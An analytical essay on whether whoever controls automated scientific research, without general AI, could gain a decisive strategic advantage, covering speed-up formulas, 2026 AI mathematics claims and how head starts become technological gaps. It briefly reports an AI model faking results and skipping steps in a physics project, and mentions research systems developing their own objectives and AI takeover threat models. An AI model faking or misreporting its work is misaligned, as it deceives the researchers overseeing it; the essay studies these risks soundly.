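# Could the first to control automated research gain a decisive advantage without general AI?

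## What automated research without general AI means, and what would count as decisive

Automated research means AI systems and equipment that carry out research from question to tested result with little or no human labour. General AI means AI that can do nearly all the work people do, including managing, persuading, governing and, with robots, physical work. Most writing on AI and world power assumes general AI, or AI that far exceeds people at everything. But machines might take over science and engineering while people still run the firms, courts, ministries and armies. A company, state or small group would control these machines if it decided what they worked on and who saw the results. It might then invent so much faster than everyone else that it gained overwhelming economic or military superiority.

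People can easily talk past one another on this subject because "research" can mean a few laboratory tasks or nearly everything a clever person does, and a lead can be enormous without being decisive.

### What automated research includes

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky named the narrower possibility PASTA, for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". He means AI that can automate essentially "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement". It may be one system or several working together. He introduced the term partly to avoid the disputes over artificial general intelligence. He thinks something narrower would be enough to change the world radically.

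The definition depends only on results, so a system can satisfy it whatever its inner workings, with or without goals of its own, and however bad it is at everything else. An activity counts as part of research if progress would slow without it. Such activities include reading the literature, choosing a problem, designing and running the experiment, noticing that the apparatus is faulty, and deciding what to try next. Karnofsky illustrates the idea by imagining an AI that learns to play a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement". Its moves include downloading papers, writing instructions for new experiments and designing manufacturing processes, and a panel of human judges scores how fast technology advances. He calls this way of training wildly impractical and expects something more piecemeal, with separate AIs for writing papers, criticising blueprints and checking for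 errors.

Much human work falls outside PASTA. It need not be able to win an election, command a battalion, settle a strike, persuade a hospital board to buy a scanner or run the company that owns it. Management and physical work are only partly excluded. Karnofsky expects "manager" AIs to divide work among other AIs, but that is a different job from managing people. Experiments in most sciences involve physical work, so automated research includes robots that can pipette, weld and measure, but not robots that can do any job in any building.

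It matters a lot whether AI automates all of research or only nearly all of it. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky says the weakest point of his own argument is the chance that AI automates only 99% of what research needs. People would still have to do the remaining 1%, which might limit how fast the rest can go. "Little or no human labour" therefore covers a range of cases, some of which may be far less dramatic than others.

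### Three cases at the border

An AI system might be able to prove theorems and design new materials but not run a factory. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2025) describes much of science as a search through possible questions, ideas, designs and tests. This system would handle the ideas and designs. In mathematics it may also handle the testing, because a proof that a computer has checked line by line is a finished result. An alloy design, however, is only a guess until someone makes a sample and tests it, so without a laboratory the system does not yet do automated research in materials science. It would if it had a robotic laboratory and some way of choosing its own targets, though it still could not manufacture materials in bulk.

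Factories do matter to research in one way, because engineers often learn how to make something in quantity by trying it on a pilot line and seeing what goes wrong. Karnofsky counts designing manufacturing processes among the moves in his game. Without production equipment, automated research would stall on every invention whose main difficulty is manufacturing, so the controller would need its own plants, or partners who have them.

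K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI is better understood as a growing range of services than as one artificial mind. A service does a bounded task, such as translating a text or proposing a chip layout, and returns the result. Research and development can also be divided into such tasks. Within AI research, he lists developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better architectures and designing chips. These tasks are loosely coupled, and none requires universal competence. In biomedicine, he lists developing techniques, implementing experiments and modelling biological systems, alongside managing projects, allocating resources and several kinds of human oversight. He finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of biomedical research, or even all of cancer research,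 as one task for one generic system to learn.

A set of such services fits the definition of PASTA, since a collection is enough. But Drexler's full set includes services that develop new ones whenever a client needs something no existing service provides. He considers the whole set equivalent to general intelligence, and subtitles his report *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*. Research without general AI therefore requires a narrower set, which covers the roles in research but not those in governing, selling and fighting. If AI research is among the automated fields, the set may not stay narrow for long, because the controller can order the missing services. "Without general AI" would then describe a phase, perhaps a brief one. A controller whose automated research covered only chemistry or aerospace could stay in that phase much longer.

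Today's research systems fit the idea of automated research without general AI least well. They run on the same kind of general language model as chatbots and coding assistants, with added laboratory tools, instructions and training, rather than on a model that knows only one science. This resembles a route that Karnofsky sketched, in which an AI first acquires generic abilities, such as learning from a textbook or brainstorming about a problem, through vast amounts of trial and error, and then learns a particular science about as efficiently as a human student does.

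Drexler's partial answer is to distinguish knowledge and the capacity to learn from competence at a job. A translation system might benefit from knowing psychology, history and chemistry, but it would still only translate. This distinction works for a system whose developers have optimised it hard for one task. It works less well for a language model that keeps most of its other abilities, because nothing technical stops the owner of an AI chemist from asking it for a campaign speech. Current systems count as "without general AI" only because they still fall short of doing nearly all human work, and how much research they can carry out from start to finish is an empirical question.

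### Whether research already requires general AI

A sceptic can use that last case to object to the whole question. A biologist who runs a project for two years plans, budgets, deals with suppliers, reads outside her field, notices when a result looks too good to be true, wins over colleagues and gives up a favourite idea. An AI that could do all this on any problem it was given could do most office jobs. It could also research politics or war, since "which message moves these voters?" is a testable research question. On this view, nobody will ever control automated research without also controlling general AI, so it makes no sense to ask what automated research would bring on its own.

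Drexler writes that managing research requires judging rival proposals by their costs and benefits to people as well as by their technical merits. Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgement to remain integral to scientific productivity and see AI's nearer-term promise in helping scientists judge. If judgement is the part of research that is hard to automate, a system that could supply it would be most of the way to general AI.

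The usual reply is that no living scientist can do everything research requires either. Organisations divide research among specialists who could not do one another's jobs, and AI systems could divide it too. This seems to answer the claim that research needs a single general mind. It is a weaker answer to the claim that the whole collection of systems would be general, and Drexler more or less concedes in his subtitle that it would be.

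Even if the sceptic is right about where the technology ends up, a narrower version of the question remains. Abilities need not all arrive at once, and a year or two in which AI did research well and most other work badly might be long enough for whoever controlled it to get far ahead. Systems with broad abilities can also be put to narrow use. A government might own systems that could run ministries and patrol streets, but keep them in the laboratory because of law, liability or distrust. Its power would then depend on the work the systems actually did. And even a reader who expects general AI from the start has reason to ask how much of its owner's power would come from new inventions and how much from a supply of tireless AI officials, soldiers and salesmen.

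### What "decisive" means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, quotes the definition as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". Bostrom had a superintelligent AI in mind, but the definition applies equally well to a company or a state.

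The bar for a decisive advantage is very high. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* says that dominating the world may take much more than being able to threaten it with destruction, and that the holder may have to be safe from any existing or future attack. It adds that the advantage depends on the holder's situation. A technology that would have sufficed in the year 1000 might not suffice today.

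Drexler makes a related distinction between superpowers and supercapabilities. Bostrom had listed six superpowers: intelligence amplification, economic production, technology development, strategic planning, hacking and social manipulation. By his definition, an agent has one only if its abilities in that area "substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of the global civilization", so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. Drexler calls an ability that is merely enormous by present standards a supercapability. If five states can each do a century's research in a year, they all have the supercapability, but none exceeds the rest of the world combined, so none has the superpower. The question is whether the superpower of technology development is enough for a decisive advantage without the other five. Sotala leaves this possibility open, arguing that an AI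 could be dangerous with only the "crucial capabilities" that a takeover requires, and no superiority elsewhere. But the examples he works through are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, not research.

Bostrom's definition also includes the words "and other advantages", so it covers more than technology. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the book, one reader cited the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men with better technology twice brought down large empires. Others replied that the Spaniards had also taken leaders hostage, carried diseases to which they were immune, and gathered local rebels who far outnumbered them. Automated research can supply the technological part of such an advantage, but its controller would have to find allies through ordinary human politics.

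Several lesser advantages are easy to confuse with a decisive one. The simplest is a large but contestable lead. A state that was ten years ahead in aircraft, drugs and computing might win most contests with its rivals, but it would not dominate them while they could still retaliate, copy what they see and catch up later.

Sotala defines a "major strategic advantage" as a level of advantage "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophe means serious damage on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. He introduced the term because an AI, or several competing AIs, might strike long before any of them could dominate the world, and a failed attempt might kill hundreds of millions of people. Many actors can hold a major strategic advantage at once. The large nuclear powers arguably hold one now, and Sotala comes close to saying so when he remarks that whoever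 commands a nuclear arsenal could start a third world war without superhuman intelligence. A major strategic advantage is also different from a lasting lead. A controller of automated research could gain the advantage by inventing a pathogen, even if it had no lasting lead, while a very long lead in semiconductors might not provide it.

Market dominance is also different from a decisive advantage, because a firm can own nearly all of a market and still be subject to taxes, courts and police. In the comments on Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that if a project with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. A ten-thousandfold rise would give it a modest fraction of world output. He thought a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might suddenly have 90% if something it happened to own,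 such as capacity for AI research, became the most valuable thing in the world. But he thought others were much more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to start seizing theirs.

RAND, the American policy research organisation, uses "decisive economic advantage" to mean a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower cannot restore the balance. This is stronger than market dominance because it concerns whole economies and does not fade. It is weaker than Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" because a country can still have its missiles even as its economy falls further behind every year.

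"Complete world domination" is a hard standard to test against evidence. Pimpale's more workable standard, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, is whether an actor could, on its own, stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own while it continued developing. Such an actor would eventually dominate, even if it conquered no one at first. This standard suits automated research well because it depends on who can keep inventing.

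### Being able to dominate and wanting to

Bostrom distinguishes the capacity to dominate from the willingness to use it. The usual example is the American atomic monopoly. According to Pimpale, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, and senior officers argued for a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up. Eisenhower recoiled from the expected deaths, saying "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets," and the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise.

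The advantage may not have been decisive. A reader of Grace's post objected that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would hardly have defeated it. Grace added that a small group inside the United States could not easily have taken the same route, which matters when the controller of automated research is a company. The episode is a weak example of decisive advantage, but it does show that a government can believe it has an opportunity and not take it.

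In Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argues that an artificial system would lack many of the things that hold people back in such a position, such as their reluctance to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. With automated research and no general agents (general AI systems that plan and act in the world over long periods towards a goal), people still make the decision, so their caution and scruples still matter. Drexler expects senior leaders to keep strategic choices for themselves, since strategy seldom needs a machine's speed and an AI that can make excellent decisions can equally well propose excellent options. Sotala describes how leaders might lose that control in practice: the AI officially only advises, but its advice has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk a job by going against it. Karnofsky also warns that PASTA systems might develop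 objectives of their own. That would be a different danger, because the argument about a controller assumes that the systems do what the controller asks.

Unlike Bostrom, Pimpale includes "plausible political will" in his definition of a decisive advantage, because he argues that a weapon its owner would never use, even in retaliation, hardly counts. His example is a germ that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few, which a terrorist group might accept but a democracy would not. The example is fair, but there is a practical reason to keep capacity and will separate. Rivals are likely to respond to what a state is able to do, which they can often estimate, rather than to its intentions, which are harder to read and may change with the next leader.

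### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case that control of automated research could bring decisive strategic advantage runs as follows.

1. Automation speeds up invention greatly. The measure is the speed-up factor, the number of years of progress at the old, human pace that automated research delivers in one calendar year.

2. A head start becomes a technological gap that survives copying. The head start is the time between the leader's first use of automated research and the first rival's. The technological gap is how far ahead the leader then is, in years of progress at the old pace. In Cold Takes' *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* the suggestion is that a few months' lead could put one side effectively hundreds of years ahead. Drexler also thinks that proprietary, fast-improving tools could open wide gaps between competitors, although he considers automated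 research just as compatible with many independent groups. Diffusion works against the gap: technology spreads by publication, trade, imitation, hiring and theft.

3. Inventions can be turned into output and weapons in time, that is, before rivals close the gap. Somebody has to build the plants, train the crews and find out what fails outside the laboratory, and without general AI much of that labour is human.

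4. These overwhelm rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. The obstacle is the secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an enemy's first attack. According to Pimpale, a decisive advantage has to break at least one of the conditions on which deterrence rests: that the victim's leaders are alive and willing to order retaliation, that their forces can carry it out, and that the blow would hurt the attacker in a way it cares about.

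5. Nobody at home or abroad stops the controller. A company answers to a government with police and an army, and a government to courts, voters and its own officials. Foreign states that see the advantage coming may sabotage the project or attack before it is complete.

The conclusion needs all five premises, so this route to it cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. The premises also depend on one another. A higher speed-up factor makes a short head start more valuable. Secrecy slows copying and keeps opponents from reacting, which helps with the second and fifth premises. Some weapons depend on secrecy entirely, such as Pimpale's example of an AI company's hidden drone swarm, which is useful only while the state does not know about it. But secrecy works against the third premise, because turning inventions into an arsenal takes suppliers, building sites and thousands of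 workers, which are much harder to hide than a laboratory.

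## How far automating research speeds up invention

The first premise, that automation greatly speeds up invention, depends on which parts of research machines can do. An invention usually passes through six steps: choosing a problem, working out a theory of how a solution might work, designing it, testing it by experiment, scaling it up for production, and taking it through trials and approval. The first three are mostly thinking, but the last three need physical materials and time. Technicians cut metal and grow cells, engineers run an engine until a blade cracks, and regulators wait to see whether patients are still well after two years.

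Thinking and doing overlap in research. Experimenters spend much of their week planning experiments and analysing results, which software can take over, and a good part of any approval is paperwork. Even AI research, which is done in data centres, involves waiting and infrastructure upkeep. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It divides AI research roughly between scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve computing power, and engineers, who write the code, keep the runs from crashing and fix bugs. At the time of the workshop, AI systems helped most with the engineering.

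### The bottleneck formula

Let p be the share of research time that AI automates, and k the number of times faster that share then runs. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If a project used to take 1 unit of time and automation makes a fraction p of it k times faster, the automated part now takes p/k and the rest still takes 1 − p. The whole project therefore speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/k). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a system gains when only some of its components get faster.

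If AI does the work that used to take up 90% of a project's time, and does it 100 times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of its old length, so it runs about 9 times faster. If AI does the work that used to take up half the time, the project can never run more than twice as fast, however fast the AI is, because the other half takes as long as before.

| Share of time automated | Automated part runs 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
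|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once the machines are very fast, making them faster barely speeds up invention. The overall speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the original research time taken by the tasks that are now automated. Only a larger p can raise that limit.

"Time" here must mean calendar time, not hours of labour or the number of tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that a drug takes ten years to reach patients, six of them in trials and approval. If AI does 95% of the tasks, but those tasks all fall in the other four years, p is 0.4 and the drug can reach patients at most 1.7 times as fast.

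Karnofsky worries that AI might not be able to automate the last 1% of research. If that 1% takes 1% of the time, research could still go up to a hundred times faster, which would be more than enough for the first premise. But his examples of what might be missing are running experiments and getting regulators to allow them, which may be a small share of the tasks but take most of the time. He also grants that AI systems able to do everything people do might still have to wait for real-world experiments. He expects closer study to support his view, but admits that he has not spelled out how each activity could become fast.

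The formula can be used to check claims of large speed-ups. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes, as an illustration rather than a forecast, AI making undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, so that a century of progress happens by 2040. For a tenfold speed-up, p must be at least 0.9 even if the automated part takes no time. Building the sensors and testing them at sea would have to fit into a tenth of the time the whole cycle takes today. The same paper quotes Microsoft's chief executive on compressing 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. That is also a tenfold speed-up, and it would require chemists to spend no more than a tenth of their calendar time today waiting for lab work.

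### Ways round the bottleneck

An optimist can argue that AI will speed up the physical part too. If AI makes that part m times shorter, the overall speed-up becomes 1 / ((1 − p)/m + p/k). With p at 0.5 and k at 100, cutting the physical work to a fifth (m = 5) raises the speed-up from about 2 to about 9.5. The disagreement is therefore largely about how big m can get.

Choosing experiments better can speed up invention even if each test takes as long as before. If an AI system finds the right compound in ten tests where a chemist would have needed a hundred, bench time falls to a tenth. Pruet and colleagues mention evidence that AI systems can outdo people at predicting experimental results. The gain is probably smallest in new areas of research, where there is the least earlier work to predict from, and a final confirming test is still needed. Pruet and colleagues also quote a warning from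 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that good predictions from a wrong theory might keep a field using that theory for longer.

Simulation replaces physical experiments with computing. Toner and colleagues note that this already works for many robotics tasks. But a simulation contains only what its makers know, so it helps an engineer rearranging well-understood parts much more than a biologist trying to find out what the parts are.

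Robotic laboratories still run physical experiments, but they can work through nights and weekends and eliminate queues. They can also run many experiments at once, though this helps less in the many fields where researchers use the result of one experiment to choose the next, which Toner and colleagues call serial experimentation. A robotic laboratory could try every possible next step in advance, but if each result leaves ten options, covering every route three steps ahead takes a thousand experiments, and six steps ahead takes a million.

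Parallel work speeds up invention more when it is spread across many projects than when it is concentrated on one. The formula describes how long a single project takes, but a controller with enough equipment could run a thousand at once. A thousand useful results a year is fast progress even if each took a year. Running projects in parallel helps less when each invention depends on the previous one, as with successive generations of jet engine, and the controller would still have to obtain the equipment for a thousand projects.

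Some of the delay in developing a technology comes from legal requirements rather than physical limits. A state developing a weapon for its own forces can waive approvals that it would require of a drug company, but if it skips test flights, there is some risk that the weapon will not fly.

Karnofsky suggests that AI might need to keep improving only four technologies: computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. These would supply one another with energy, materials and computing power, so slow progress in medicine would not matter much. Fewer fields would then need near-total automation, but these are all hardware fields, and automating each one would be as hard as before.

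### Mathematics, where nearly everything is thinking

If automating research speeds up invention anywhere, it should do so in mathematics, which needs no laboratory, pilot plant or regulatory approval. The results reported in 2026 are remarkable, but most come from OpenAI's own accounts of models that outsiders could not test.

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each of which solved or substantially advanced a long-standing problem. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at its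 public prices. People then used the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts.

In September OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company said that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can develop a singularity in finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the solution took about 88 hours, and that formalising and verifying it took 17 more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their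 ideas, which OpenAI denied. If they are right, the 88 hours leave out some of the human work behind the proof.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts. They cover 372 families of results, which the company selected after giving about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. In *On mass-produced math*, an independent analysis, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of the company's best public chatbot, which they estimated very roughly at $100 to $1,000. On that estimate, all 372 cost between $37,000 and $372,000, excluding the failures.

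Quality is harder to establish. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for frontier mathematics. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worried about the majority that no computer had checked and wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed on. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Sutherland responded in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat claims like this as unverified until others can use the model. Engadget wrote that an advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the results,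 but International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed them.

Converting these results into a speed-up factor would probably be a mistake. The 372 result families are about 9% of the problems posed, well below the 45% success rate that Leech and colleagues cite from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Solving a problem that has been open for eighty years does not amount to eighty years of progress, since few people may have worked on it for most of that time. But no human institution could give a competent mathematician 4,000 research problems in one exercise, and even with a low success rate, producing results for a few hundred dollars each is far beyond the old pace. The model may also have chosen some of the problems. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of certain questions, and guessed that the model had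 posed them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine on that point.

The slow part of mathematics is now checking and understanding proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, seven weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement. Mathematicians were still trying to follow a proof that had taken the model less than five days. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge had found that the Lean proof did not match the one in the paper. Hansen thought the Lean code probably did solve the problem, though by a different argument. Three days before the meeting, OpenAI had announced another three results, including a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It withheld that proof while five physicists decided what to do with it.

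A controller might care less about this than the mathematicians do. Someone who only wants to use a theorem needs to know that it is true, and a Lean proof can establish that even if nobody understands why. But a person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the intended theorem, and Leech and colleagues noted four days after the October release that nobody had done so for those results.

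### Research that happens on a computer

In one theoretical physics project, the need for human oversight limited how much AI could speed up the research. In December 2025 the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to write a research paper, guiding it as he would a second-year graduate student. Pattison (2026), in *The ‘atomic bomb’ of AI-driven science*, reports that the paper took two weeks instead of the three to five months Schwartz would have needed alone, making the work roughly six to eleven times faster. Claude repeatedly faked results and skipped steps. Schwartz spent more than 50 hours on oversight, went through 110 drafts, and secretly did his own calculations to check the model's. At 40 hours a week, the oversight alone would take a week and a quarter, so even an infinitely fast model would have cut the two weeks by less than half unless it also needed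 less oversight.

Machine-learning research is the easiest empirical science to automate, because the experiments are programs. *Nature* published a paper in March 2026 on The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that searches the literature, forms hypotheses, runs code and writes up the results with little human involvement. The technology site Stuff reports that another system, FARS, from the Singapore start-up Analemma, wrote 166 machine-learning papers in about 417 hours for around $1,100, or about two and a half hours and less than $7 a paper. The number of papers is a poor measure of progress, however. Stuff also warns that such systems may mostly add small increments to a literature that reviewers already cannot keep up with.

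The AI companies have better evidence of what automation does to a working research organisation, but they collect it themselves. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human labour, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at public prices.

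These numbers measure how much the agents work, not how much they achieve. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure does not measure how many researchers the agents could replace. In the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more and more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. This account closely resembles what the bottleneck formula describes. OpenAI gives no figure for how much faster research as a whole is going.

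### Whether faster AI research removes its own bottlenecks

So far p and k have been fixed. But if the automated field is AI research, the product is better AI, which can automate a larger share of the work and do it faster. Participants in the CSET workshop disagreed about what would result, and Toner and colleagues trace the disagreement to four views of how automation proceeds.

In the explosion picture, AI takes over an ever larger fraction of the research, soon learns any task that resists automation at first, and raises the productivity gain from 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold. In the fizzle picture, automation also spreads, but each improvement gets harder to find and capabilities level off. In the third picture, named after Amdahl's law, AI never learns certain tasks, such as starting a whole new research programme, and progress is limited by how fast people can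 do them. In the last, the expanding pie, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do. People who expect an explosion expect p to approach 1, while those who believe in Amdahl's law or the expanding pie expect something to keep it down. Someone who expects a fizzle could accept that research will be fully automated and still predict disappointing results.

The workshop's most discouraging finding is that new evidence may not settle the question in advance, because sceptics and optimists can each fit it to their own view. In mid-2025 AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take that as a sign of limited general intelligence, and an optimist as a temporary problem with the software tools. When AI masters more tasks, the optimist expects it to master the rest faster as a result, while the sceptic replies that those tasks were unusually easy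 to specify and grade.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to replace the pictures with a threshold. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. Their condition is a product of three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of AI capability × extra capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

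Algorithmic efficiency means how little computing a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. The estimated return to research is about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Capability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale the research group Epoch AI builds from many tests, and each rise in efficiency by a factor of 2.7 is estimated to bring about 6.5 points. The condition is therefore met if one more point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

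The estimate of the actual return comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points since February 2025, when estimates of any benefit were still inconclusive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% a point, below the threshold of 15%. To reach that threshold, the staff would have had to report a gain of more than ninefold.

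This calculation is rough and relies on weak data. The fourfold figure is a self-assessment, and Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, gave a figure of 1.4 to 2 times. However, the 9% figure is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the return is rising. They cite Anthropic's report that one of its models made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, compared with 50% for the 2025 models. Those decisions involve judgement, which sceptics expect people to keep doing better than AI for longer than any other part of research. On the evidence available in September 2026, AI was speeding up AI research, but not yet enough for the process to sustain itself.

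If it did cross the threshold, the effect on other sciences would still depend on their own bottlenecks. Better AI raises k in every field, but raising k soon stops helping. It may also raise m by choosing and designing experiments better, though it does not make cells divide faster. Toner and colleagues add that an AI system trained on an AI company's own work may need large amounts of real data before it is good at materials science or manufacturing, a problem they call last-mile data. How long that takes depends on how much data the system needs to learn a new job and how much trial and error the job requires.

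### Uneven progress and what a leader could do with it

Evidence from the physical sciences is much thinner than from mathematics or software. Pattison mentions Harvard researchers who used AI to scan the fine anatomy of brains seven times faster. Scanning is only one step, so if it had taken half of a project's time, the whole project would go 1.75 times faster. The same Harvard group had so far seen AI speed up research without producing many insights beyond what people had reached. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI showed promise in the search for high-temperature superconductors but had no confirmed breakthrough, and that there were very few measurements of its effect on science. Robotic laboratories were by then at work in materials science, but they show that laboratory labour can be automated and are only indirect evidence of how soon a better alloy will be used in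 aircraft.

The gap between fields will probably last, because some fields need much slower tests than others. A software developer can test a change in seconds, and an attacker looking for a flaw in a program can try the attack on a copy. A candidate drug has to be tested in animals and then in people, and researchers must wait to see how their illnesses progress. An aircraft needs flight tests, and a reactor material has to sit in radiation for years to show how it ages. Suppose that AI could do the work that takes up 95% of the time in software research and 30% in reactor research, and did it a hundred times faster. Software would then advance about 17 times faster and reactors 1.4 times faster. The percentages are guesses, but the difference would still be large if they were somewhat off.

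Automated research would therefore speed up a would-be leader's work by a different factor in every field, and its best fields might not be the ones it most wanted. Some advances in mathematics would change very little outside it. In late October OpenAI claimed, among other results, to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve certain logical puzzles. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* explains that hundreds of papers rest on the hypothesis, yet the new algorithm has no immediate practical use because it may still take far too long to run. Advances in computer security would give a leader power more directly. Pruet and colleagues use the field as an example of "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary ability in a narrow area, and OpenAI tightened the controls on its Astra model in August 2026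 after preliminary signs that it might have critical abilities in cyberattack.

Products that depend on both fast-moving and slow-moving fields would mostly improve at the slower pace. Cunningham and colleagues show this for AI itself, using a case in which two necessary processes each use computing power and AI improves only one. Progress speeds up, then stalls as the other process comes to use nearly all the computing power. Similarly, better software might transform a combat drone within months, but further gains would then depend on better batteries, engines and airframes. The leader could respond by focusing on the products that depend most on code and redesigning others so that code matters more.

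An AI company would also need other people's data. It has excellent records of its AI research but very poor records of how turbine blades fail. To automate turbine research, it would have to buy, borrow or take that knowledge from the firms that have it, and those firms would then know what it was working on.

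## How a head start becomes a technological gap, and how copying closes it

The second premise is about the period when only one side has automated research. Karnofsky suggests on Cold Takes that a few months' lead could be worth hundreds of years of technology, and he compares the imbalance to the one that let a few smallish European states take over much of the rest of the world. The size of the leader's advantage depends on the speed-up factor and the head start, and how long it lasts depends largely on how fast the rival can copy.

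### The gap without copying

Let s be the speed-up factor and L the head start in years, and suppose that the leader and the rival begin level. During the head start the leader makes sL years of progress at the old, human pace, while the rival makes only L. When the rival automates too, the technological gap is therefore

gap = sL − L = (s − 1)L

From then on, both sides make s years of progress per calendar year, so the gap stays constant as long as both keep that pace.

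If the speed-up s is 10 and the head start is half a year, the leader makes 5 years of progress and the rival half a year, which leaves a gap of 4.5 years. If s is 400 and the head start is a quarter of a year, the gap is about 100 years. To be "hundreds of years ahead", the leader would need a longer head start or a higher speed-up.

By the bottleneck formula, a 400-fold speed-up is possible only if the steps that AI cannot speed up take no more than one four-hundredth of the original time. A ten-year aircraft programme would have to finish in about nine days. Few fields outside mathematics and software could come close, so a leader that was a century ahead in some fields might be only a year or two ahead in others.

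### The same lead on the calendar

The lead looks much smaller in calendar time. Once the rival automates, it has to make (s − 1)L years of old-pace progress to get to where the leader is now, and it makes s of them a year. It therefore arrives after

delay = (s − 1)L / s = L(1 − 1/s)

which is always just under L. With a speed-up of 10 and a head start of half a year, the rival needs about five and a half months to make up 4.5 years of progress. With a speed-up of 400 and a head start of three months, it makes up a whole century in three months less about five hours. A higher speed-up widens the gap but hardly changes the delay, because the rival gets the higher speed-up as well.

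The delay matters because designs take time to build. Suppose the leader has a half-year head start and needs two years to turn a missile design into working missiles. The missiles it fields today use a two-year-old design. The rival's laboratories are less than half a year behind, so they reached an equally advanced design more than eighteen months ago. Whenever building takes longer than L, the rival's laboratories already have designs as advanced as anything the leader has fielded.

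The rival still does not have the missiles. If it builds as fast as the leader does, its own arrive about five and a half months later, and until then only the leader has them. But the rival has had more than a year and a half to work out what such a missile could do and to prepare a defence.

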